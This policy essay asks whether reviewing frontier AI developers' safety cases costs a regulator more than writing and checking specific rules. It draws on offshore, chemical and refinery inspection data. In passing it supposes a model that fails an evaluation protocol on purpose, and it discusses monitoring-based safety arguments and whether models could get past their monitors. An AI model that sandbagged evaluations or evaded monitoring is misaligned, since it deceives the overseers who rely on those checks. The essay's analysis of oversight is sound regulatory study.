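There is a good argument that reviewing a safety case is easier than writing a rule. Someone writing a rule has to find precautions that will work for every developer it covers, including for models that don't exist yet. A reviewer looks at one model, using evidence the developer has paid for, and can ask questions. One counterexample may be enough to reject a claim. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used the CrowdStrike outage to challenge its claim about stealth, without having to work out how DeepMind should have shown that Gemini was safe. METR could see that a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" proved little, without designing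 a better survey.

But in both examples the reviewers found a fault. To accept a safety case, however, a regulator has to be confident that it contains no serious faults, including omissions. Working out beforehand what a good submission should contain, as Dallas advises, is close to specifying good practice for one system at a time.

Assessment can also fail badly. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, found that its safety case had been worthless as a warning. In *Zen and safety cases* (2017), he said that the exercise, which the military had outsourced, produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe and missed obvious risks. He listed prior assumptions of safety and audits that looked only at process among the faults of the military's system. Such audits are presumably cheap, but a regulator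 can't use them to determine whether a safety case's argument is right.

Hazards Forum adds that different inspectors, assessing the same installation at different times, reach different conclusions. It makes this complaint on behalf of operators and gives no figures. Still, such disagreement suggests that safety cases are hard to judge.

Rejecting a weak safety case is probably easier than writing a good rule, but it is much less clear that accepting a strong case is easier. Reviewing saves less work when the regulator needs to be more confident, so the high risk that justifies paying for reviews also weakens the claim that reviewing is easier than writing rules.

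Two of the assumptions are also hard to reconcile, because regulators are supposed to know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues reply that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise they need and can ask independent experts for the rest. That is reasonable, but a regulator that hires enough experts to judge safety cases will also be better at writing rules. The argument for reviews is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the regulator is least able to do them.

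### How a review could pay for a rule

Suppose reviewers of one developer's safety case discover that a model can fail protocol P on purpose, and that extra training on the test tasks reveals what it can really do. The regulator can then write a rule requiring the extra training. When another developer reaches the same level of capability a year later, an official only has to check that the training took place. The first review took 600 hours, but some of those hours went into research that the regulator would otherwise have had to commission before writing the rule.

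Buhl and colleagues imagine rules gradually replacing safety cases in this way for models of a given capability, while the newest models still need safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends turning safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate, because such standards are more objective and make developers more accountable.

Whether starting with safety cases saves the regulator time depends on the caseload. In the invented example, suppose five developers each submit one safety case a year for two years, and the regulator then writes rules. Over those two years it spends 5,000 hours on writing guidance, 1,000 on updating it and 6,000 on ten reviews, for a total of 12,000. If it had started with rules that take 20,000 hours to draft and last five years, the two-year share of drafting would be 8,000 hours. Updates would add 4,000 hours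 and checks 200, for a total of 12,200. Waiting therefore takes the regulator no extra time, even if the reviewers learn nothing. If each review also saved 300 hours of drafting, the rules would take 17,000 hours to write instead of 20,000.

With 20 cases a year, the two years of safety cases take 30,000 hours and the two years of rules take 12,800. The reviews would have to save 17,200 of the 20,000 drafting hours to make up the difference, which is hardly plausible. A regulator with that many cases would do better to follow Kaplow's advice to commission the research and write the rules early.

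Lawmakers have learned from companies' practices in a looser way. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, four companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing the risks of their models. By December 2025, twelve had done so, and the frameworks had informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Safety practices are therefore more mature than they were in 2024. But the California and New York laws require large developers to publish a framework and let them decide much of its content, so these laws are closer to management-based rules than to a rule requiring protocol P. Because lawmakers learned from published documents, their experience doesn't show that regulators' reviews would have taught them more.

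A regulator also learns different things from different kinds of review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company followed its framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. A compliance review could show that a company ran all its planned tests, but only an adequacy review would show whether those tests are worth requiring from all other companies.

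A safety case may also be a poor source of lessons for regulators. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of defending the model, especially when the company would release it anyway. Greenblatt would rather companies publish risk reports that give the evidence for and against danger. A regulator looking for practices to codify would probably learn more from a report that included failures.

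The usual objection is that risk reports relieve developers of the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for it, the lack of proven danger may seem like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. That doubt is about public disclosure, and applies less where a regulator can refuse a release. A reader who replied to the post noted another difference, that companies need not tie risk reports to new models. If a regulator received one report from each company every six months, its caseload would no longer depend on how often they released models.

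### Whether the lessons carry over and last

Some of what reviewers learn from one developer may not apply to the next. Schuett and colleagues say that the best way to draw out a model's hidden abilities can differ significantly between models, so a developer's own employees are uniquely placed to do it. If so, extra training that exposes one model's abilities may not expose another's. The variety among models that makes rules hard to write also makes it harder to derive them from individual cases. Safety cases are also likely to contain trade secrets, and a regulator might not be able to write a useful rule without revealing one.

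Lessons about reasoning carry over more easily. Any reviewer can use METR's point about the survey, whichever company ran it. But these lessons belong in the guidance on what makes a good safety case. They would make later reviews quicker without giving the regulator a rule to replace them.

Lessons may also go out of date as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through four kinds of argument:

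- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- the developer's controls would stop it
- the model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

Buhl and colleagues also doubt that developers can keep relying mainly on arguments from inability for long. A regulator might spend three years learning how to test whether models are too weak to be dangerous, and then receive a safety case in which the developer concedes that the model is dangerous and relies on monitoring. The regulator could still use much of what it had learned about testing, since it would need to know whether the model could get past the monitors, but it would have to start learning about the monitoring itself.

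The old rule could still apply to less advanced developers as they reached the earlier level of capability. This would be valuable because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. However, Schuett and colleagues want their demanding regime to focus on companies at the frontier, and a company that reaches last year's level may no longer count as one. The rule will justify the cost of the reviews only if the law keeps covering models according to what they can do, even when they are no longer at the frontier.

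In a 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues reject the "hard standards" that Clymer and colleagues recommend, but they still want more standards for frontier AI. They explain that in other industries, regulations and standards supply many of the detailed requirements a safety case has to meet. Carmakers, for example, have an international standard, ISO 26262, that defines levels of safety integrity. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so a reviewer has to judge whether a developer met a requirement and often whether it chose the right one.

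These positions are compatible if standards cover parts of the evidence and leave the overall argument to the developer. For instance, a standard could set out how to run a capability test, and the developer would still have to explain why the result shows that its model is safe. Hazards Forum makes a similar point about industrial regulators, who don't have to learn a custom method for each assessment if operators use standardised ones. A regulator that codified such methods one at a time would make its reviews cheaper, and might then have less reason to replace them with rules.

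## The case for moving the cost to developers, auditors or software

Even with standardised methods, somebody has to review each safety case. Supporters of safety cases can answer that the cost of review is no reason to avoid them, because the regulator doesn't have to bear all of it. The regulator can bill the developer, rely on auditors the developer pays, or use software for much of the reading. It can also assign each company permanent supervisors, who learn its systems once and use that knowledge in many decisions.

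### Charging by the hour

HSE bills offshore oil and gas companies for the time it spends on them. The fee for a safety case is the number of hours inspectors spent on it multiplied by a set hourly rate, according to HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024). Charging starts when the safety case arrives and ends when HSE tells the company its findings, and it includes time spent planning, writing up and asking the company for more information. The bills can be large, since HSE's example assessments range from 133 to 1,110 hours.

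The hourly rate covers inspectors' pay, their managers, offices, computers and training, as well as industry research and the upkeep of guidance for companies and inspectors. Fees can therefore pay for part of the set-up cost as well as the verification cost. In the invented example, guidance on safety cases takes 7,500 hours to write and update over five years. If the regulator reviews 25 safety cases in that time, it can recover the whole amount by adding 300 hours to the bill for each 600-hour review.

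A regulator can charge for checking rules too. HSE charges for considering requests for exemptions, which it compares to assessing a "mini safety case submission". A regulator could likewise charge the pilots in Diver's example who want to fly past 60. If it recovers the cost of every hour spent checking rules or reviewing safety cases, its net cost is zero, and the break-even caseload no longer matters to its budget, though it still matters to how many people the regulator needs.

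Hourly charging also gives developers a reason to write clearly. HSE warns companies that the time it spends will depend on the quality of their submissions, so a company that sends in 800 disorganised pages pays for inspectors to read them. This incentive may be weak for frontier AI developers. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, a 600-hour review would cost $300,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

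The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses a simpler charge. Each large frontier developer must pay a "pro rata share" of what the state expects to spend on administering the Act, plus any deficit from earlier years. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If five developers paid equally, one whose poor filings caused 1,000 extra hours of work would pay for only 200 of them. The state would recover its costs just as well as under hourly charging, but a careless developer would have less reason to improve its filings.

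The main objection to both kinds of fee is that they don't by themselves supply the specialists needed to review safety cases. HSE charges for investigating accidents, yet it reports that investigations have a "serious impact" on its planned work, because inspectors put other jobs aside to do them. The invented regulator has ten specialists, who together can do about 24 reviews a year. If 40 safety cases arrive each year, developers will pay for 40 reviews, but the regulator will need 17 specialists to do them. Until it finds seven more, its backlog will grow by about 16 cases a year.

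Fees help if low pay is keeping specialists away and the law lets the regulator spend the money on higher salaries. But if very few people can judge safety cases, the regulator will mostly be bidding against the developers it regulates to hire them.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Auditors provide their own staff and save the regulator money. The Illinois Act requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. This applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

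The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which require it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking.

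The Illinois audit is mostly a compliance review of a management-based rule, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Assessing internal controls takes judgement, but the Act doesn't define "internal controls", so two auditors might examine quite different things. Illinois has therefore given auditors the cheaper job of checking compliance, and has not asked anyone to do the equivalent of a safety-case review.

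Six companies have promised audits sooner. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point self-regulatory plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

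The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of 2026. By then, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for completing the audits. Since the companies are regulating themselves, these audits don't yet replace any official review.

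Auditors could save a regulator far more time if they reviewed whole safety cases. Suppose the invented regulator receives 20 cases a year, which would take its own staff 12,000 hours to review. If auditors do the reviews instead, the regulator spends 40 hours reading each report and repeats one review in ten to check the auditors' work. It also spends 1,000 hours a year approving and supervising audit firms. The total is 800 + 1,200 + 1,000 = 3,000 hours, a quarter of what it would otherwise spend. The break-even caseload rises from about 8 to about 44, so safety cases would take the regulator less time than specific rules even with a fairly large number of developers.

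Those savings depend on the auditors being competent, which somebody has to establish. The Illinois Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But it has no procedure for licensing auditors, so the developer in effect decides who is competent, and the state may discover that an auditor is incompetent only from a bad report. A government could license auditors itself, which would be safer but would bring back some of the work that using auditors was meant to save.

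In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about the White House Accord. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from an accreditation requirement.

Officials may be unable to tell from an audit report whether the auditor looked hard enough, because the relevant parts may be redacted. Under the Illinois Act, the developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish it and send it to the state, after removing whatever it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions then too.

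Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor every year, so an auditor who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. This is true even though the Act forbids the two to have a financial interest in each other and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. A regulator could remove much of the temptation by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute, but it would then have to run the fund and the assignments. Even an honest auditor could be thorough about the wrong things, as the outsourced safety case for the Nimrod aircraft showed.

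Outside auditing also does not relieve the shortage of experts. In the example, auditors spend 12,000 hours on reviews and the regulator spends 3,000 overseeing the auditors, so together they need 15,000 hours of skilled work instead of 12,000. Audit firms may be able to hire faster and pay more than a government can, but some of the people they hire will be people the regulator wanted.

### Supervisors who stay with one company

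With permanent supervision, the regulator does the work itself but makes the same people responsible for one company over a long period. The US nuclear regulator has resident inspectors with offices at power plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors can also work from outside the company's building, as British bank supervisors mostly do. Their location matters less than their ability to demand documents, question staff and attend meetings at any time, without waiting for the company to submit something.

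Bank supervisors spend most of their time on regular reports and examine a few subjects much more closely. They usually start by asking whether the bank manages its risks well, and look at the underlying data if an answer worries them. An AI supervisor might similarly start by asking how a developer decides that a model is safe, then try to reproduce a test result that looks too good.

A permanent supervisor saves time by not having to learn the same things again. Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct a description of DeepMind's system, which such a supervisor would already have had. Suppose 400 of the 600 hours in the invented review go on learning how the developer trains and tests its models, and the other 200 on the argument. If the developer releases six models a year, six separate teams would need 3,600 hours. One team that kept its knowledge would need 400 + 6 × 200 = 1,600 hours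 in the first year and 1,200 in later years, as long as the developer didn't change its methods much.

But supervisors are also paid between releases. Two full-time supervisors work 3,000 hours a year, which is less than the six separate reviews would take. A team of 15, the lower end of the Federal Reserve's range, works 22,500 hours. That is enough for more than 37 separate reviews of a single company, so using a team that large to save time on safety cases would be very expensive.

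Supporters of supervision between releases want it for reasons other than saving time on reviews. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a regulator that reviews safety cases only at release would miss any danger in the meantime. Supervisors might notice that danger. A fair comparison would therefore count what they find between releases, the hours they save on each review, and the cost of employing them when they find nothing.

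The best objection is that supervisors may start to protect the company. They talk to its staff every week, may come to share its view of the risks, and may hope for a much better-paid job there. Because supervisors use a lot of discretion, a sympathetic one can do more damage than an official who only checks filing dates.

Regulators can limit this by moving supervisors between companies, but they lose some of the supervisors' knowledge when they do. With six releases a year, this adds fairly little work. Over three years, one team would spend 400 + 18 × 200 = 4,000 hours on reviews. Replacing the team every year would raise the total to 4,800, compared with 10,800 for separate reviews. With only one release a year, replacing the team every year would eliminate the saving. These figures probably understate the drawbacks of rotation, because learning which employees give straight answers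 takes longer than a few weeks of study.

Rotation also does little about supervisors who hope for a job in the industry. A regulator could ban them from joining a developer for two years after they leave, but that would make its jobs less attractive to the people it already struggles to recruit.

### What software could take over

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI progress will make AI regulation cheaper to comply with. They expect AI systems to run safety tests, compile reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. Some burdens will remain, such as physical security, tests that need human participants, and any rule that makes a developer wait six months. The paper is mainly about developers' costs, but its proposals would also change the regulator's work.

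One proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. The paper's example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that make a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the testing for this, and a small company might not be able to afford it. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify the models the law covers. The system must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It must also cost at most $10,000 per evaluation and produce a summary that a person can review.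 All these figures are illustrative.

Once the trigger is met, an official could check a model cheaply. Before that, the government has to find out whether the tool is good enough. To be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Even a tool that misses 1% has about a 5% chance of catching 299 out of 299. It is hard to see where 300 such models would come from. Researchers could make variants of a few dangerous models, but the variants would resemble one another, so catching them all would prove less. Experts would also have to determine whether each model is dangerous, using the slow tests that the tool is meant to replace.

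O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that triggers would be hard to design and that the danger might arrive before the tool does. In that case, the regulator would save money because the law would not yet be in force.

They also suggest that regulators could inspect developers less often if they use approved compliance software, or presume that those developers are complying until someone shows otherwise. That would save hours on each developer, but the regulator would have to approve the software and make sure that developers weren't feeding it misleading information. Preferably, the regulator would also make sure that more than one company sold it.

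O’Keefe and Frazier think all this will work best if regulators automate some of their own work as well. An agency's AI could compare many drafts of a rule, analyse public comments and answer developers' questions almost immediately. It could even keep a developer's confidential information from human officials unless a dispute arose. These uses would mostly make rules and guidance cheaper. The paper does not discuss how software would judge a safety case, although the steps of a review suggest where it could help:

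| Step | What software could do | What a person would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a developer filed on time | Everything | Settle disputes |
| Compare the filing with the rule | Nearly everything, given access to the tested and released models | Interpret gaps in the wording |
| Look for omissions in a safety case | Compare it with earlier cases and a list of expected contents | Decide what a new kind of system needs |
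| Test the argument | Search for counterexamples and missing steps | Decide whether a counterexample is fatal |
| Weigh the evidence | Rerun tests and trace figures back to raw data | Decide whether a dangerous model could have produced the same results |
| Accept or reject the case | Draft the reasons | Make the decision and answer for it |

Software could do almost all of a rule check, but that saves at most 20 hours per case in the invented example. It could speed up many more hours of work in a 600-hour review, even if a person makes every important judgement. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to DeepMind's argument, and a program could search for such counterexamples to every claim in a safety case.

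False alarms and missed faults would both limit the software's benefit. False alarms waste the regulator's time. If a safety case contains 300 claims and the software wrongly objects to 10% of them, a person has to deal with 30 false alarms. At four hours each, that takes 120 hours, a fifth of the full review, so a tool with this many false alarms could still be worth using. Missed faults take none of the regulator's time, but they leave the public exposed to a dangerous model.

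O'Keefe and Frazier give no measured error rates for software that does this work, and the rate of missed faults would be hard to measure. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but whether protocol P would have exposed a dangerous model depends on facts outside the document. Regulators could plant faults in good safety cases and count how many the software finds. This test is worth running, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Regulators could also test their human reviewers this way, since their error rates may be no better known. If inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, as Hazards Forum complains, some of them are probably wrong.

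The regulator also has to decide whose software to trust. It will probably want a very capable model to read a difficult safety case, and the company that sells the model may have written the case. Using a competitor's model avoids that conflict of interest but creates another, and developers may refuse to let a rival's system read their secrets. Running a model on the regulator's own computers would protect the secrets, but the regulator would need staff to maintain and test it.

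Automation also does not clearly favour safety cases over rules. If software halves only the time it takes to review a safety case, the break-even caseload in the invented example doubles, as before. If it halves only the time for writing and updating rules, the break-even caseload falls from about 8 to about 3. If it halves the time for every task under both methods, the break-even caseload stays at about 8, and the regulator needs half as many staff hours under either method.

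## What checks and reviews have cost regulators in hours, money and delay

The examples so far used invented figures of 20 hours for checking a developer against specific rules and 600 hours for reviewing a safety case. Real figures exist, mostly because regulators that charge for their time have to log it. The best come from offshore oil and gas, chemical plants and high-rise housing.

### Offshore installations in Britain

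HSE publishes five worked examples to help offshore companies estimate their bills. Each gives the staff time spent assessing the safety case for one new installation, counting 7.4 hours as a day. HSE raised its offshore rate from £322 to £332 an hour on 1 April (HSE, 2026), and the last column uses the new rate.

| Installation | People on board | Staff days | Hours | Cost at £332 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
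| Gas platform, normally unattended | 12 at most | 18 | 133 | £44,156 |
| Deep-water drilling rig | about 90 | 38 | 281 | £93,292 |
| Two linked production platforms | about 80 | 85 | 629 | £208,828 |
| Floating oil and gas production unit | 35 to 40 | 110 | 814 | £270,248 |
| Cylindrical floating production and storage vessel | 47 | 150 | 1,110 | £368,520 |

The average assessment took 593 hours, so the invented figure of 600 is realistic for this industry. But the longest assessment took more than eight times as long as the shortest, and HSE doesn't explain why.

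The cylindrical vessel's safety case took 296 hours longer to assess than the other floating unit's, possibly because the vessel was unusual. It is the only installation that HSE describes as novel. Inspectors can compare an ordinary platform with others they have already assessed, but an unusual one raises new questions. The amount of oil can't be the main reason for the differences in assessment time, because the vessel could process 30,000 barrels a day, half as much as the other floating unit. The number of people at risk can't be the main reason either, because the drilling rig carried the most people and its case took only 281 hours. The unattended gas platform's case probably took so little time because the platform was simple and usually had nobody on it. Some of the variation may also come from how well the safety cases were written. Five examples are too few to separate these causes.

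They are also at least as old as the 2015 edition of the HSE guide, which lists the same five with the same hours. They leave out time that HSE records as inspection, which includes discussing a particular safety case with a company before the company submits it, follow-up questions that don't delay HSE's conclusion, and visits to check whether the installation matches its description. The full cost of a review is therefore somewhat higher than the table shows.

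A typical offshore inspection takes three inspectors about ten working days each, or 222 hours in total, and costs about £73,700. On these figures, a review takes about 2.7 times as long as an inspection, far less than the 30 times in the invented example.

However, an offshore inspection is a poor example of checking a specific rule, because inspectors use it partly to judge whether the company is following its accepted safety case. It makes more sense to count these inspections as time spent on safety cases. HSE inspects each installation up to twice a year, and one inspection a year for five years would take 1,110 hours, as many as the longest review in the table.

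### The first 216 safety cases

A regulator that introduces safety cases to an existing industry receives many at once. This happened to HSE after the 1988 fire and explosions that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), companies had submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993. HSE then had two years to decide on them, because after that no installation could legally operate without an accepted case.

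At 593 hours each, all 216 would take about 128,000 hours, or two years' work for 43 specialists at 1,500 hours a year each. The real total may have been quite different, since the five examples describe new installations. But the work was heavy enough that HSE made it its offshore division's highest priority.

The division had planned to complete 118 assessments by the end of March 1995 but had completed 92. It had eight months left to assess up to 124 remaining safety cases, so it needed to complete more than 15 a month. It had completed fewer than six a month since the submission deadline. Inspectors must have been partway through many of the remaining cases, so the position was probably better than it sounds.

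Much of the work was asking companies questions. When inspectors found a problem, they ranked its severity and sent the company a formal note. By March 1995, they had sent 588 notes of the two most serious kinds. Thirteen described problems that the company had to solve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 described problems that might prevent acceptance. HSE counted 545 of the 588 as resolved.

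HSE then examined what the notes had achieved in a limited number of safety cases. About 10% of the notes had led to tangible safety improvements, meaning changes to equipment or significant changes to management systems. Another 45% had led companies to clarify their arguments, and the remaining 45% to supply extra information. If the 10% rate held for all 588 notes, about 59 led to a tangible improvement.

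Nine in ten notes led only to changes in documents, which gives some support to sceptics in the industry who complained that safety cases generated too much paperwork. But inspectors often can't tell whether missing information in a safety case points to a real safety problem until the company has explained it. Some of the changes were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks were tolerable, then withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK. HSE estimated that the major changes cost companies between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

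HSE argues that the indirect effect of reviews may be at least as great as the direct effect, because companies that expect a thorough assessment will look for faults before submitting. That is plausible but hard to measure. The evaluation also compared the risks in 13 safety cases before and after the companies' planned improvements. Expected deaths on those installations fell from 4 a year to about 1.2. However, the companies and their contractors calculated the risks themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE thought that commercial plans and other regulations also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from its reviews.

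Some of the work may have been avoidable. One company complained that it had to prepare separate safety cases for installations of identical design, which also gave HSE more documents to assess. HSE complained that some of the 13 safety cases it had received for new designs came too late for its assessment to have much influence on the project. Companies know the details of a design only when the work is well advanced, so a detailed safety case almost always arrives late. A regulator that wanted to read AI developers' drafts early, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, would probably have the same problem.

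### Chemical plants and warehouses

British chemical sites allow a closer comparison, because HSE has published hours for both reviewing and inspecting the same site. Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report, which is a safety case under another name. They must also revise it at least every five years, as BIS's *Review of enforcement in chemicals industry COMAH* explains. (BIS was the British business department, and COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards.)

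HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010) describes a petrochemical plant with up to 287 people on site. HSE staff took 511 hours to assess its safety report and 45 to inspect the plant. For a group of agrochemical warehouses with about 25 people, the assessment took them 142 hours and the inspection 44. Including the hours of an environmental agency that also took part, the assessment took 11 times as many hours as the inspection at the plant and about four times as many at the warehouses.

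The two inspections took almost the same time, even though the plant was much more complicated. Inspectors can choose a few things to look at, whereas the plant's safety report ran to seven volumes and the warehouses' to one. But at the plant they looked specifically at issues the 511-hour review had raised. If HSE had skipped that review, inspectors might not have known what to look for, and 45 hours might not have been enough.

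Sites with smaller quantities of dangerous substances don't need a safety report. HSE's six examples of inspections at these sites range from 14.5 hours at a plastics site to 144 at a polyethylene plant, with an average of 63. The inspections still involved judgement, since they often covered the company's whole system for managing safety.

Irish fees suggest a wider gap. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority charges €600 a day, according to its *Charging for Services*. Assessing a safety report costs €6,000 for the first ten days and can take up to 40 days, for a maximum of €24,000. Smaller sites submit only a policy for preventing major accidents, which costs €600 to assess. A safety report therefore costs 10 to 40 times as much, though it also covers a more dangerous site. The starting fee for a safety report falls by half when a company updates it after five years or makes a significant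 change. This gives some support to the earlier assumption that a repeat review might take 300 hours instead of 600, but a price list doesn't show how long updates take.

Regulators may not know in advance how much work a site will need. When chemical companies complained that fees were hard to budget for, HSE replied that it could not forecast the hours because they depended on what inspectors found. This also makes it harder for the regulator to plan its own work. HSE staff spent 996 hours on an oil refinery's safety report, the most demanding of its chemical examples. Five reports like that would take 4,270 more hours than five like the warehouses', a difference of nearly a year's work for three specialists.

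Investigating an accident can take a regulator as long as a review. HSE spent 1,114 hours investigating a serious fire at a refinery, and its environmental partner spent almost 100 more. If reviews prevent even a few such fires, the regulator recovers some of the time it spends on reviews, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

### Judgement inside a rule system

American refineries don't have to submit safety cases, yet federal inspectors have spent about as long on each refinery as HSE spent on that one report.

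Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, has had a process safety rule to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The rule is management-based because it requires companies to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, maintain their equipment and audit themselves. In its *Chevron Richmond Refinery Regulatory Report* (2014), the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, explains how the rule differs from a safety case. Under the OSHA rule, a company must control the hazards it identifies, but neither the company nor OSHA has to determine whether it could reasonably do more. Under a safety case, the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

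In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Fairfax (2007), then OSHA's head of enforcement, told Congress that comprehensive refinery inspections often took hundreds of hours and sometimes thousands. OSHA planned to inspect all 81 refineries under its jurisdiction before the end of 2008. It would give inspectors a list of the conditions most likely to be dangerous. It expected to have trained 280 inspectors in process safety by that autumn.

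Each OSHA refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, 40 times the 25 hours for an average OSHA inspection (Marshall, 2012, *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*). If OSHA inspected all 81 refineries, it spent about 81,000 hours on them. It completed the last inspections in 2011, more than two years late.

The violations help to explain why. Some were simple to establish, such as missing diagrams of pipes and instruments, or tests the company had never done. Others required engineering knowledge, including the most common one, a failure to show that equipment followed good engineering practice. Inspectors also found hazard analyses that overlooked human factors, such as how operators would respond to alarms. Finding what a company's analysis has left out is much like looking for omissions in a safety case.

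The British refinery's safety report took 1,086 hours, including the environmental agency's time, which is only 86 more than the 1,000-hour American refinery inspections. If a rule saved only 86 hours per case, the break-even caseload in the invented example would rise from about 8 to about 52. One British refinery is not enough for a reliable estimate, and the tasks differed: HSE's hours don't include visiting the refinery, and the American inspections were part of a special programme. Still, the similarity is a good reason to doubt that a rule will be quick to check just because it is a rule. A regulator that enforces rules carried out both the 25-hour and the 1,000-hour inspections. The longer ones required much more judgement, although refineries are also much larger than most workplaces.

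For its next programme, which covered other chemical plants, OSHA planned shorter inspections. Inspectors asked a few questions about selected parts of each plant, much like the "deep thin slice" that Dallas recommends. By the end of a trial in 2011, inspections that led to citations had averaged 8.4 violations each, compared with 11.2 for each refinery inspection. OSHA still found plenty of violations, though these counts don't show how serious they were.

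Until 2015, OSHA measured its work mainly by counting completed inspections. This gave staff an unintended incentive to choose less demanding ones, as Kapust (2019) acknowledged in *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*. In 2015, OSHA began to count a routine inspection as one "enforcement unit" and a process-safety inspection as seven. It said in the trade magazine ISHN that it based these values on historical data. In the first year, OSHA carried out 234 process-safety inspections, which counted for 1,638 units.

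Seven units doesn't mean exactly seven times as many hours. The formula that OSHA used for the original weights is

units = ½ × (L_type / L_all + H_type / H_all)

where L is the average number of days an inspection lasts from start to finish and H is the average number of hours it takes. For all inspections, L was 36 days and H was 27.8 hours. Inspections that lasted seven times as many days and took seven times as many hours would score seven, and would take 195 hours each. But inspections that lasted only twice as many days and took 12 times as many hours would also score seven, and would take 334 hours. The weight is good evidence that process-safety inspections needed several times the usual resources, without being an exact measure of staff time.

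In 2019, OSHA changed the weight of a process-safety inspection to five. The new system multiplies a base weight for the resources needed by a factor for the agency's priorities. Process-safety inspections share a group with inspections after deaths and catastrophes, which has a base weight of 2.5 and a factor of 2. OSHA says that the old and new units are not comparable, so the change doesn't mean that the inspections became easier.

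Recorded hours can also be lower than a proper check needs because a regulator has too few inspectors. California, which enforces its own workplace rules, made three planned inspections of Chevron's refinery in Richmond between 2006 and a major fire there in August 2012. The inspections took 150 hours in total, an average of 50 each, according to ISHN's *CSB Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*. The state's inspectors earned 46% less than people in equivalent refinery jobs, and CSB's *Status Change Summary* says this made it hard to attract and keep competent staff.

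### Revisions in Australia

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, publishes much better figures on its caseload than on the time each case takes. It received 114 safety cases in the year to June 2025, of which 16 were new and 98 were revisions, according to its *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report*. A forecast based only on new installations would therefore have missed 86% of the caseload.

NOPSEMA issued 99% of its safety-case notices within the legal time limit, even though submissions had risen from 94 the year before. Reviews evidently don't have to cause long delays when an established regulator has enough staff. The figure is limited, however, because NOPSEMA counts an assessment when it first formally notifies the company, and that notice may not be the last.

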